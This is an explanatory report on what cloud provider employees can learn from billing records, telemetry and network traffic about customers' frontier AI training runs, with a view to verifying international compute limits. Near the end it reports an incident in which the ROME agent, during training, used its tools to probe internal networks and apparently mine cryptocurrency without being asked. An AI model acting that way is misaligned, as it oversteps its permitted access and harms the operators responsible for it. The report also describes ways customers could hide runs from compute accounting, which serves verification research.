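# What cloud provider staff can see of customers' frontier AI training runs

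## How frontier training runs are rented and who works at the provider

Many developers of large AI models train them on computers rented from another company. A company that rents out computers, including AI chips, over a network is called a compute provider, or more commonly a cloud company. Its customer, or tenant, runs its own software on the rented machines. The provider supplies the building, power, chips and repairs, and the customer decides what the chips compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes this arrangement to cost, because advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips, these data centres are very expensive to build, and large operators benefit from economies of scale.

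The provider's employees learn things about their customers while doing this work. If governments agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, they would want to know about breaches, and employees who keep the machines running might notice one.

### What providers sell

The simplest product is the on-demand machine, which a customer rents by the hour. Customers with steadier needs buy reserved capacity, meaning chips that the provider sets aside for them for a fixed period. The largest customers reserve whole clusters, which are thousands of chips in one place with the network that connects them. CoreWeave, a US company that mainly rents out AI chips, offers pay-as-you-go access but earns most of its revenue from committed contracts, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. At the end of 2025, these contracts ran for about five years on average. They are generally "take-or-pay", meaning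 the customer owes the money even if the chips stand idle.

The biggest providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, are called hyperscalers. They sell general-purpose computing to many kinds of customers, and renting out AI chips is only one of their businesses. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller providers called GPU clouds, or "neoclouds" in the trade press, mainly rent out AI chips, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). The best known, CoreWeave, had 43 data centres and 2,189 employees at the end of 2025. Amazon Web Services has around 100,000 employees.

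Several hyperscalers compete with CoreWeave and are also its customers. A developer may therefore rent from a hyperscaler that rents from a smaller cloud, and staff at the smaller cloud may know the hyperscaler's name but not the developer's.

A frontier training run is a training job large enough to produce a model near the most capable of its time. A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Typically, groups of chips each process a portion of the training data, calculate how the weights should change, and pool their corrections before the next step begins. These steps repeat for weeks or months, so the chips need a very fast network between them, called the interconnect. Serving a finished model to users takes far fewer chips per copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that a large training run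 takes thousands of chips, while holding some of the best models of 2024 takes about ten, or perhaps 128 to serve them more efficiently. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the US research institute RAND, count any use of thousands of AI chips for several months as large-scale.

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its number of operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication on a chip. Chips never run at their peak speed for long. A job's utilisation is the share of peak speed it achieves, and Baker and colleagues treat about half as common for training. Because utilisation varies, two customers with identical clusters can do quite different amounts of training in the same month.

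### How much frontier computing is rented

Staff of an outside provider can see only the runs on rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is the best starting point for estimating how many runs that includes. It covers five US developers and gives their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The last column below also draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

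| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Presumably mostly Google's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Presumably mostly Meta's, some rented |
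| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its own group's |

So two of the five developers mainly rent, and three mainly use chips they or their parent companies own. By the median estimates, the two renters account for about 48% of the five developers' combined capacity. That figure is uncertain, because the range of estimates for Google DeepMind alone would move it between roughly 41% and 53%, and it leaves out the leading Chinese developers.

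The 48% figure also covers all computing, not just training. OpenAI split its 2025 capacity about evenly between serving users and research and development, and in 2024 most of its research computing went into experiments instead of final training runs. The rented share of frontier training could therefore be higher or lower. "Around half" is a fair estimate, but anything more exact would be a guess.

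Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as still mostly renting their computing power in 2026, from providers including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Both are reportedly interested in owning hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026. SpaceX has begun renting out part of its own capacity, to customers including Anthropic and Google. The people who can observe one developer's training runs can therefore work at several companies. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner.

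Companies that train on their own chips also employ technicians and network engineers. Heim and colleagues want a compute provider's duties to apply to in-house supply too, so that a company cannot escape them by labelling its usage internal. Unlike a cloud provider's staff, though, these employees would be reporting on their own employer.

### Who works at the provider

Sales staff meet the customer first. CoreWeave says it fits each deal to the customer's choice of chip, business goals and intended use, such as training or serving models, so sales staff often hear a stated purpose before anyone switches on a machine. Capacity planners then find the power, floor space and hardware. Together, sales staff and planners know the customer's name, the number and type of chips, the site and the dates. These are plans and can change. CoreWeave, for example, advertises that customers can move capacity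 between training and serving as their needs change.

Billing staff handle records of what a customer rented, for how long, and how heavily the customer used the machines. The contract determines how much of this usage data they see. An on-demand bill varies with the hours rented, but a take-or-pay invoice is the same whether the cluster is idle or busy.

Cluster operations staff keep the machines working using telemetry, the measurements that the provider's equipment records automatically, such as traffic, power draw and errors. CoreWeave's monitoring software, Mission Control, tracks chips, network and storage in real time and identifies machines likely to fail. An operator can tell from telemetry that several thousand chips have been running hot for six weeks. Whether the operator also knows which customer is using them, and for what, depends on how the provider organises its tools. Some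 people on site may not work for the provider. CoreWeave, for example, leases many of its buildings and may not control equipment such as the generators in some of them.

Network engineers manage the interconnect. Their tools show how much data moves between which machines and when. This matters because training regularly pools corrections across machines, which creates unusual traffic. The engineers can do this work without reading the data itself.

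Among the provider's staff, support engineers work most closely with the training run. When a run stalls, the customer's engineers describe the problem to them and may share error messages or explain what the software was doing at the time. CoreWeave, for example, gives customers direct access to its technical experts for troubleshooting. A support engineer may therefore learn much more about a run than a billing clerk would, but only when a customer asks for help, and only what that customer chooses to share.

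Security teams look for intruders and stolen accounts. At CoreWeave they also monitor the company's own employees for insider threats, so they could notice an engineer who searched a customer's records out of curiosity or conscience. Abuse teams, where they exist, handle complaints that a customer is breaking the terms of service. Compliance staff check customers against export controls and sanctions.

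Most of these jobs require little or no customer content, meaning the customer's code, data and model weights, and none of them gives an employee all the facts about a training run. Suppose a treaty capped training runs at a certain number of operations. To recognise a breach, an employee would have to know who the customer was, how many chips it used, how long and how hard they ran, and that they were all training one model. The salesperson knows the customer's name and the chip count. The operator knows that the machines were busy, the network engineer can tell whether they worked together, and someone in support may have heard the word "training". None of these facts is suspicious by itself, and in a company of 100,000 people it's possible that nobody puts them together. At a smaller cloud provider, one engineer may do several of these jobs for a handful of large customers, which would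 make the facts easier to combine.

### Why verification proposals count on staff

Interest in such employees comes mainly from research on how parties to an agreement could verify that the others are keeping to it. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. Three are technical and use security features in the chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with personnel, and national intelligence agencies. The reasoning is that large groups find it hard to keep a secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 names 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini names 1,254.

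In outline, the proposed whistleblower programme would have the developer or data-centre owner declare what it is doing with its chips. Relevant employees would then regularly visit a building secured by the verifier. All visits would last the same length of time, so that their length would not reveal an informant. During a visit, an employee could confidentially read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and say whether they are true. Employees who are unaware of any violation may still know something that contradicts the declaration. For example, a technician who replaced forty failed chips in March could dispute a claim that the hall was empty that month without knowing what the chips were for. Interviews would cover similar ground, but the hope there is that people who have agreed to lie will do so unconvincingly.

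Scher and Thiergart, the more optimistic of the two teams, rate both whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible in less than a year, while many of the technical methods they review need several years of development. They would add guarantees of asylum, reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and neutral places for interviews. Their ratings are rough estimates of whether states could set up such programmes. Baker and colleagues are guarded about how often the programmes would catch cheating. They can point to precedent, since tips contributed to some $2 billion or more in fines by the US securities regulator in 2023. But a government bent on cheating could confine the secret to a small, loyal and closely watched group, and automation may also reduce the number of engineers who need to know. Baker and colleagues expect that the staff who build and maintain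 data centres might remain, which would make them more important witnesses than they are now.

Provider staff get little attention in this literature. Scher and Thiergart's interviews are for "personnel working on AI development", which fits a developer's researchers better than a cloud company's technicians. Baker and colleagues give more detail. They list a known cluster's oversight and management staff among the people who would know of its undeclared use, and for a hidden data centre they add construction, operations, security, finance, procurement and legal staff. They also note that OpenAI thanks Microsoft Azure in its paper for infrastructure work on GPT-4 but apparently names none of Azure's employees, so the count of 287 excludes them. They concede that a company as large as Amazon Web Services could send only its most relevant employees to the verifier.

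Their list sorts people by function, however, and does not separate the developer's own employees from those of a company that rents it the chips. Baker and colleagues plan for a case in which a government has drawn chip makers, cloud providers and users into the same deception. A provider that doesn't know its customer is cheating has less reason to silence its staff, but those staff also know less about the training run.

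Whether provider staff could be useful witnesses depends on what they can see, what they are allowed to look at, and whom they may tell. Heim and colleagues argue that billing information and basic technical data, most of which providers already collect, would probably let a provider distinguish training from other work and estimate its size, though not find out what data went into the model. Their claim is about a company that sets out to combine its records, and a single employee might not be able to do the same. Contracts, encryption and access controls may also close off records that a provider's equipment could easily produce. Whom staff may tell depends on confidentiality duties and on the law that protects people who break them. For example, a network engineer might have a tool that displays the traffic between a customer's chips, but be allowed to open it only when the customer reports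 a fault, and have nobody outside the company to whom she could lawfully describe what she saw.

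## Billing records and compute accounting

Providers must know what each customer rented to charge for it, so every training run on rented chips leaves billing records. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that providers bill in chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour), which can be converted into a total number of operations. In 2024, Heim and colleagues developed this conversion into what they call compute accounting, a method for estimating how many operations a customer has used or could have used. Researchers were still working from that method in 2026.

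Their description of what providers record draws on the privacy policies of six companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud, CoreWeave, FluidStack and Lambda Labs) and on six interviews with large and small commercial providers, held between October 2023 and February 2024. This evidence is thin, because privacy policies list what a company may collect, not necessarily what it does collect, and six interviews can't cover a whole industry. Better evidence is scarce, though, because no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage.

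### Five layers of records

Heim and colleagues sort the records into five layers, from the customer's identity down to its code. In the table below, a node is a single computer, which may hold several AI chips.

| Layer | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
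| Billing-related data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster-level data | Power consumption, traffic between nodes | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node-level data | How busy each chip's processing cores and memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload-level data | Code, training data, training settings | No | Unclear |

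Customer information is the easiest kind of data to fake, because a shell company can give a real address and pay from a real bank account. However, few customers rent enough chips for a frontier training run, so a provider could investigate each of them closely. Heim and colleagues suggest copying the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's ultimate owner. Compliance staff would do this work, while a billing clerk normally sees only the name on the account.

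Billing-related data is much harder for a customer to falsify, since the provider itself switches the machines on. A customer can't use 40,000 chips and persuade the provider that only 4,000 were supplied. But the customer can split the rental across several accounts or providers, so that each set of records is accurate but incomplete.

The paper's main table describes cluster-level power and network data as already collected, but its appendix attributes the practice to "some" providers. A customer could distort these measurements by running its job inefficiently, for example by leaving chips partly idle. Heim and colleagues think the waste might deter many customers when a single run costs tens of millions of dollars. It would be less of a deterrent to a government determined to hide a run.

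A provider's access to node-level data depends on how the customer rents. On a virtual machine, the provider's software runs beneath the customer's operating system and can measure how heavily the chips are used. Customers who rent "bare metal" get the whole physical machine and run all the software on it themselves, which makes node-level data difficult for the provider to collect, although it still controls the network. Providers typically design their services so that they can't inspect or keep customers' code and training data.

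Later work suggests that these layers have changed little. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits in which a cloud company would combine billing records with logs of which chips it allocated to whom. They would add telemetry such as utilisation or power draw only "where available", so they don't assume that every provider has it. They also class the audits as novel, meaning that nobody currently uses them to check compliance with export controls. CoreWeave's Mission Control software suggests that at least one large GPU cloud now routinely gathers some node-level data, though checking a chip's health doesn't necessarily involve keeping a record of how hard it worked.

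### Estimating operations from a bill

Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical estimate, which relies on billing data, from an empirical one, which relies on measurements of the hardware. The theoretical estimate is a multiplication:

*operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time in seconds*

The number of chips and the time come from the provider's billing records. Providers record time in units ranging from seconds to hours for on-demand machines, and from days to months for reserved ones. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specifications. Invoices don't show utilisation, so anyone estimating compute has to assume a figure. This assumption greatly affects the estimate, because Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of job, the hardware and the software.

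The result is what Heim and colleagues call a compute budget, which the customer can use for one job or divide among many. No job can use more than the whole budget, so the estimate is an upper bound for each job, provided the assumed utilisation is at least as high as the real one. Suppose a clerk assumes 34% utilisation and calculates that a customer could have used 10^26 operations. If the real utilisation was 50%, the chips performed about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the clerk's maximum was too low. A clerk who wants to rule out a breach should therefore assume that the chips ran close to their peak speed. For an estimate of what probably happened, a utilisation between a third and a half is more reasonable.

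Avellar and Grunewald use the same formula, which they take from Heim and colleagues, so their agreement with the earlier paper isn't independent evidence that the method is accurate. Where the provider hasn't measured utilisation, they use a default value. They propose that the provider add up all of a customer's jobs, check the total against the chip-hours billed, and report it twice a year to an accredited auditor or to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. They rate the audits' effectiveness as medium.

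### Measuring instead of assuming

The empirical estimate replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements. The most direct measurements come from performance counters, circuits on a chip that count events such as executed instructions. Reading them may require the chip maker's software. Heim and colleagues say it would be unusual for a provider to collect detailed counts on an individual customer, and that the provider's terms of service would need to explain the practice clearly.

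Memory traffic is a less direct measure of how much a chip calculates. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, so the amount of data it fetches gives some indication of how many operations it performs. If a program performs 100 operations for every byte it fetches, and the chip fetches 2 trillion bytes a second, it is performing about 200 trillion operations a second. But this ratio varies between programs, so someone who doesn't know what program is running has to guess it.

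Power is the easiest of these to measure without touching the customer's software. A node draws considerably more electricity when working than when idle, so a power log can show whether a cluster was busy. It is less useful for estimating how much computation the cluster did, because power doesn't rise in proportion to speed and moving data also uses energy. Calibrating the measurements for a particular chip model may improve the estimate.

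Even a perfect counter would give only an upper bound on a single job's compute, since it counts everything the chips do. During a long training run, the same cluster may also run tests and small experiments, and engineers may discard several hours of training after a fault. Heim and colleagues also treat empirical totals as upper bounds, because nobody can be sure that every operation contributed to the job.

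Some of the extra operations come from the training method. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later, which engineers call recomputation. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 operations while its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. Both figures can be correct, because the lower one counts the operations the model requires and the higher one counts those the hardware performs. At the same ratio, a run that needed 7 × 10^25 operations would register as 1.05 × 10^26 on the counters. An employee who read them might report a breach of a 10^26 limit when the developer had complied with it. An agreement would have to specify which operations count toward the limit, and provider staff would need to know which ones do.

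Chips with tamper-proof counters of their own operations would remove some of the guesswork. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several designs, including one that would seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The review cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of such mechanisms. In the near term, it favours using chips' existing counters for domestic regulation where providers cooperate.

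### How many chips make 10^26 operations

The figure of 10^26 comes from a 2023 US executive order, which required developers to report training runs above that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold is still a convenient example. The Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when Heim and colleagues were writing, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. With 34% utilisation and a run of 90 days, the calculation is as follows:

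- 90 days × 86,400 seconds a day = 7,776,000 seconds
- 989 trillion × 0.34 = about 336 trillion operations a second for each chip
- 336 trillion × 7,776,000 = about 2.61 × 10^21 operations for each chip over the whole run
- 10^26 ÷ (2.61 × 10^21) = about 38,200 chips

Heim and colleagues, however, give a figure of around 60,000 H100s in a footnote, for the same 90 days and the same 34%. The footnote doesn't state a peak speed. Getting 60,000 would require lowering the utilisation to about 22%, the peak speed to about 630 trillion operations a second, or the run to about 57 days. The figure may include an unstated allowance, for instance for faulty chips, or it may be a mistake. Either way, it would make a poor rule of thumb, because staff who looked only for customers with 60,000 H100s would overlook one with 40,000, which could cross the threshold in three months.

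Reasonable changes to the assumptions move the answer just as far:

| Utilisation | Number format | H100s needed for 10^26 operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 16-bit | 60,000 (roughly) |
| 34% | 16-bit | 38,200 |
| 50% | 16-bit | 26,000 |
| 34% | 8-bit | 19,100 |
| 100% | 8-bit | 6,500 |

The number format matters because the H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Developers can use them for part of a training run, and the bill is the same whichever format they choose. The last row is unrealistic, since no training run keeps its chips at full speed for 90 days, but it gives a safe lower limit on the number of chips needed. A customer with 5,000 H100s could not have reached 10^26 operations in that time, however efficiently it used them. A customer with 30,000 could have done so under some of these assumptions but not others.

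### The same calculation with current chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's, have grown to make up most new spending on AI chips. In Nvidia's GB200 systems, each Blackwell chip has a peak speed of about 2,500 trillion operations a second in 16-bit format, roughly two and a half times the H100's. About 15,100 of them could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation.

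Training runs have also grown. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary is Grok 4's, a SpaceXAI model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. This may be out of date, since the same summary lists the largest known data centre at the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, whereas the November update gives 1.5 million for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI also finds that the computing used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The last row of the next table therefore shows a run five times the size of Grok 4's, to illustrate one more year of growth.

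| Size of run (operations) | H100s for 90 days | Blackwell chips for 90 days | Time on all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 38,200 | 15,100 | 2.3 days |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 191,000 | 75,600 | 11.5 days |
| 2.5 × 10^27 (illustration) | 956,000 | 378,000 | 57 days |

All the figures assume 34% utilisation and 16-bit numbers. Using an entire data centre of that size for one job would be unusual, but the last column shows how much the time required has shrunk. In 2024, a run of 10^26 operations took months on a very large cluster. On the largest site of 2026, it could fit within one monthly billing period, and an invoice with only a monthly total would not show that the work was done in a few days.

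Despite their limits, billing records could be better evidence than outsiders have. When developers publish too little about a model to calculate its training compute directly, Epoch AI has estimated it from the model's performance, using benchmark scores in the case of language models. This is reasonable without access to the provider, but two models can achieve similar scores after different amounts of training. An employee who knew how many chips the developer had rented, and for how long, could at least check whether those chips could have supplied the estimated amount of compute.

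### What a billing clerk could conclude

Suppose that a clerk prepares an invoice for 38,200 H100s over 90 days, which comes to about 82.5 million chip-hours. The customer has reserved the chips under a take-or-pay contract. Using the formula with 34% utilisation, the clerk arrives at 10^26 operations. At least four explanations would fit that invoice:

| What the customer did | Operations performed | Largest training run |
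|---|---|---|
| Trained one model at 34% utilisation | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Trained five models of GPT-4's size, one after another | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Served a finished model to users at 10% utilisation | 2.9 × 10^25 | None |
| Left the chips idle | None | None |

The figure for GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 operations, is an outside estimate, and 10% is an example of low utilisation. Only the first customer would have reached a limit of 10^26 operations per training run, because the second did the same total work in runs well below it. This scenario is plausible. In December 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) used the site's estimated computing power to calculate how many such runs it could complete each month.

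Other details in the billing records could help indicate what a customer is running. Tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast interconnect suggest large-scale training. A single run is less likely if the contract divides the chips among several distant sites. Providers also measure the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. Heim and colleagues expect frontier training to involve little communication with the outside world, whereas a model in service exchanges messages with its users all day. But text takes up very little data, so a small data transfer charge wouldn't prove that the customer was training.

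A billing clerk may see only part of a customer's usage, because a large customer can hold several accounts, which different employees may handle. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that the provider link every record to a unique customer identifier before adding up the operations. The total would still leave out operations on chips that the customer rented from other providers.

The clerk can establish with confidence how much computing capacity the customer had available. This is enough to rule out a frontier run for most customers, since very few rent the thousands of chips it requires. The clerk can also recognize some false declarations. If a developer told an international inspectorate that it had rented 5,000 H100s from a provider that spring, a clerk who had billed it for 38,200 would know that the figure was wrong.

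A more careful developer would declare all of its chips and lie about their use. Scher and Thiergart describe a check for this in which inspectors would verify as many of the declared uses as they could, partly by rerunning samples of the work, and then calculate whether the remaining capacity was large enough to hide a violation. Suppose they confirmed that 70 million of the 82.5 million chip-hours went to serving users. Even at 90% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, the remaining 12.5 million would allow only about 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the limit. The clerk could supply the total chip-hours, but confirming the declared uses would require the developer's cooperation and access to its work.

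Without that access, staff would have to use telemetry. A power log would show whether the chips had been idle. Measurements of how busy the chips were could help distinguish training from serving, because training tends to keep chips working at a constant rate, while the load from serving usually varies with demand. Researchers have built software that sorts jobs on this basis. Distinguishing one large run from five small ones is harder, because the chips may look equally busy in both cases. Knowing which machines were exchanging data with one another helps with this.

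## Network traffic: fault finding at Alibaba Cloud

Chips have to exchange data when they train one model together but not when they train separate models, so network records can help to tell one large run from several small ones. Providers also have a commercial reason to watch this traffic, because one faulty part can halt a job on thousands of chips. Engineers at Alibaba Cloud have described in detail how they find such faults without access to the customer's code.

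### Why training leaves a pattern

Frontier models are too large for a single chip, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. They run several copies of the model and give each copy different training data (data parallelism). Within each copy, they place successive layers on different groups of chips, and each group passes its results to the next (pipeline parallelism). They also split single calculations among several chips (tensor parallelism), usually inside one machine because this produces so much traffic. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job on 512 chips, with eight copies of the model, eight stages in each copy and eight chips in each stage.

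Each round of training therefore produces a pattern in the network traffic. While the copies work through their own data, the chips mostly calculate, and fairly little traffic passes between machines. Then chips that hold the same part of the model in different copies exchange their corrections to that part's weights, which causes a burst of traffic before the next round begins.

On Alibaba Cloud, a round typically takes about 30 seconds. Liu and colleagues plotted the traffic of one typical job's network cards over 15 minutes and found regular peaks with little or no traffic between them. The peaks in their graph reach only 15 gigabits a second because the monitoring averages traffic over each second. The true peaks come close to the cards' full speed of 200 or 400 gigabits a second.

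According to @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a summary of a talk on the network that Alibaba Cloud built for training, general cloud computing generates millions of small data flows, while training produces a few periodic bursts of around 400 gigabits a second on each machine. This difference led the company to redesign its network, which can connect 15,000 GPUs in a single section. An engineer there could suspect that a cluster was training a model without using special software.

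The exchange of corrections also makes training fragile. No chip can start the next round until the slowest one has finished. Liu and colleagues report that a connection failure of more than four seconds can bring down the whole job.

### Working out how a customer has divided its model

SkeletonHunter is a fault-finding system for Alibaba Cloud's container service, in which customers package their code and data and the provider runs the packages on shared machines. The service has over 40,000 GPUs and handles about 2,000 jobs at a time. SkeletonHunter sends small test messages between network cards to check for delays and losses. Testing every pair of cards in a 2,048-card job would take 34 minutes, so the engineers wanted to test only the pairs that the job uses. In a 512-chip example, each card could plausibly exchange data with 64 others but does so with only nine.

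The customer's settings would reveal which nine, but Alibaba Cloud doesn't have access to them. SkeletonHunter infers them instead:

1. It records how much data passes through each network card every second.
2. It converts these measurements into frequencies, which give each card a recognisable rhythm.
3. It groups cards with similar rhythms. They probably hold the same part of the model in different copies, since every copy does the same work on different data.
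4. It uses the size of the groups to find the number of copies. If 512 cards fall into groups of eight, there are eight copies with 64 chips each.
5. It compares the timing of the bursts to put the pipeline stages in order, because earlier stages show the same burst sooner.

With this information, a full test of 2,048 cards takes 25 seconds.

Between March and August 2024, SkeletonHunter found 4,816 network failures. Engineers checked its alarms by hand and found 98.2% correct. They estimate that it caught 99.3% of all failures, although they relied on customers' feedback to learn what it had missed. These figures measure how well it finds faults, which it could do well even if it sometimes misjudged how a customer had divided its model. Liu and colleagues expect it to infer this division less accurately when customers are only testing software or use new ways of dividing the work. The jobs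 it monitors are also small by frontier standards. The largest in the paper's chart of job sizes uses 2,048 GPUs, and Liu and colleagues describe physical clusters, which SkeletonHunter doesn't cover, as better suited to professional customers.

A test of *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) at Huawei Cloud, another Chinese provider, gives more direct evidence. LLMPrism uses network switch records, which list the start time, duration, size and addresses of each transfer. Huawei's engineers know which machines each customer rents, but not how many jobs run on them. LLMPrism therefore assigns any two chips that exchange data to the same job and repeats this until the groups stop growing. It then merges groups that occupy the same machines, because chips inside one machine can communicate without using the switches. Finally, it separates pipeline traffic, which comes in transfers of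 constant size, from the more varied transfers between copies of the model.

LLMPrism correctly identified every job, and how its owner had divided the model, from one minute of records. It also reconstructed the timing of the training rounds with an error of less than 0.3%. Huawei has used the system since October 2024 on a platform for hundreds of internal users and partner organisations. These users had no reason to disguise their traffic, so LLMPrism may be less accurate for a customer that did.

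### What Aegis records

Aegis, another of Alibaba Cloud's systems, collects more from inside the machines. According to *Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2025), the company put it into service in September 2023 and has used it on dozens of large training clusters. The first version combined error logs from computers, network cards and switches with the log that the customer's training software produces. To find the causes of slowdowns, Aegis also uses more than 20 measurements, including how busy each chip is, its temperature, and how many calculations it completes per second.

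A record of calculations per second could make compute accounting much more accurate, because an employee could add up the calculations over the whole run instead of assuming a utilisation rate. But Alibaba Cloud collects the figure to find slow chips, and Dong and colleagues don't mention anyone using it to calculate a total.

The second version, which the company deployed widely in June 2024, uses a modified communication library, the software through which chips exchange data. The library counts how many exchanges each chip has started, how many transfers the chip has requested, and how many of those have finished. If every chip in a job except one has started its 5,000th exchange, that one must have failed while calculating, and the others are waiting for it. If all of them have started the exchange but one has unfinished transfers, the fault is in the communication.

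These counters also show how far a training run has progressed, because the number of exchanges rises with every round. At 30 seconds a round, a 90-day run would have about 259,000 rounds. An engineer who followed the counters could tell that a job had run for months, without learning what the model was for.

Alibaba Cloud considered adding more intrusive monitoring to customers' own code, but this would have required new authorisation agreements, which its engineers expected most customers to refuse. Replacing the communication library doesn't require changes to that code. The published results come only from Alibaba's own model team, because data on outside customers is confidential. For that team, Aegis reduced the time chips stood idle during fault diagnosis by 97% and the number of restarts by 84%.

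### One large run or several small ones

Network records make it easy to recognise five models being trained at the same time, because the chips form five groups that don't exchange data with one another. It is harder when the five models are trained one after another, because the same chips work together throughout and the only visible break may be a pause between models.

Pauses are also common within a single run. In one cluster with around 10,000 GPUs, Dong and colleagues counted between 100 and 230 critical failures a week. Any of these could force a job to restart, so a network engineer would need another way to tell a new model's run from a restarted one. A change in the traffic's rhythm might help, but it isn't conclusive, because developers can train a second model with the same settings as the first or change the settings partway through a run.

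For example, Alibaba's own team had more restarts in August 2024, when it moved from pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data) to fine-tuning, which adapts the model afterwards. The move involved many planned experiments. Dong and colleagues could explain the increase because they worked closely with the team. With an outside customer, they might have seen the increase without knowing its cause.

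| Fact about a job | Evidence in the network | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips work together | Which ones exchange data | High, at least when the customer isn't hiding anything |
| Length of a training round | Time between bursts | High, under the same condition |
| Stalls and restarts | Bursts stop and resume | Easy to notice, but hard to explain |
| How the customer divided the model | Rhythm, order and size of transfers | Good for common methods, doubtful for new ones |
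| Approximate size of the model | Amount of data in each burst | Possible in principle |
| Training data, purpose and abilities | None | None |

The amount of data in each burst gives a rough estimate of the model's size, because the copies exchange a correction for every weight. It is only rough because developers can compress these corrections. The limit in the last row is firmer, since a model trained on poetry and one trained on weapons research would cause the same bursts if they had the same design and settings.

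Some newer training methods also produce less regular traffic. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and learns from them. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an AI model called ROME, cites earlier work in which the attempts took roughly 70% of the time. During the attempts, chips generate text much as they do when serving users. The chips then train the model in short bursts, and ROME's developers move chips between generating and training. An engineer watching this traffic could easily mistake part of a training run for ordinary use of a finished model.

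### The ROME firewall alert

ROME is an agent, a model that carries out tasks by using software tools and running code. Its developers trained it on Alibaba Cloud, and *Let It Flow* describes a security alert during the training. Early one morning, the cloud's managed firewall, which checks traffic against security rules, flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. They included attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The training team hadn't noticed anything unusual in its own measurements, and it met urgently to deal with the alert.

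At first, the team suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its records of the model's activity, and the two matched. During training, the model had used its tools to take network actions that nobody had asked for.

The provider's equipment detected the problem before the customer did, but identifying the cause required records of the model's actions, which only the training team had. The provider and the customer belonged to the same group, since the developers were research teams within Alibaba, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. An outside customer might have investigated privately and told Alibaba Cloud only that it had fixed the problem.

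*Let It Flow* says the training team received the warning and does not indicate that anyone outside the company heard about it at the time. It also does not say whether an Alibaba Cloud employee read the alert first or the firewall notified the team automatically. Warning the customer makes sense when the customer is the likely victim of an attack, but it would be a poor way to expose a developer that was breaking an international agreement, because the developer itself would receive the warning.

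A firewall might not flag a training run that exceeds a treaty limit. ROME's traffic was flagged because it broke security rules, but such a run could involve only permitted transfers between a customer's own machines. Most of its traffic would also stay on the interconnect, while firewalls typically filter connections to other networks.

### Whether staff see patterns or alerts

On an ordinary day, a network engineer at Alibaba Cloud probably sees alerts about faulty parts. When SkeletonHunter finds a problem, it notifies the network operations team and stops new jobs from using the affected machine or network card. The engineer needs to know which part to repair but has little need to know whose model is affected.

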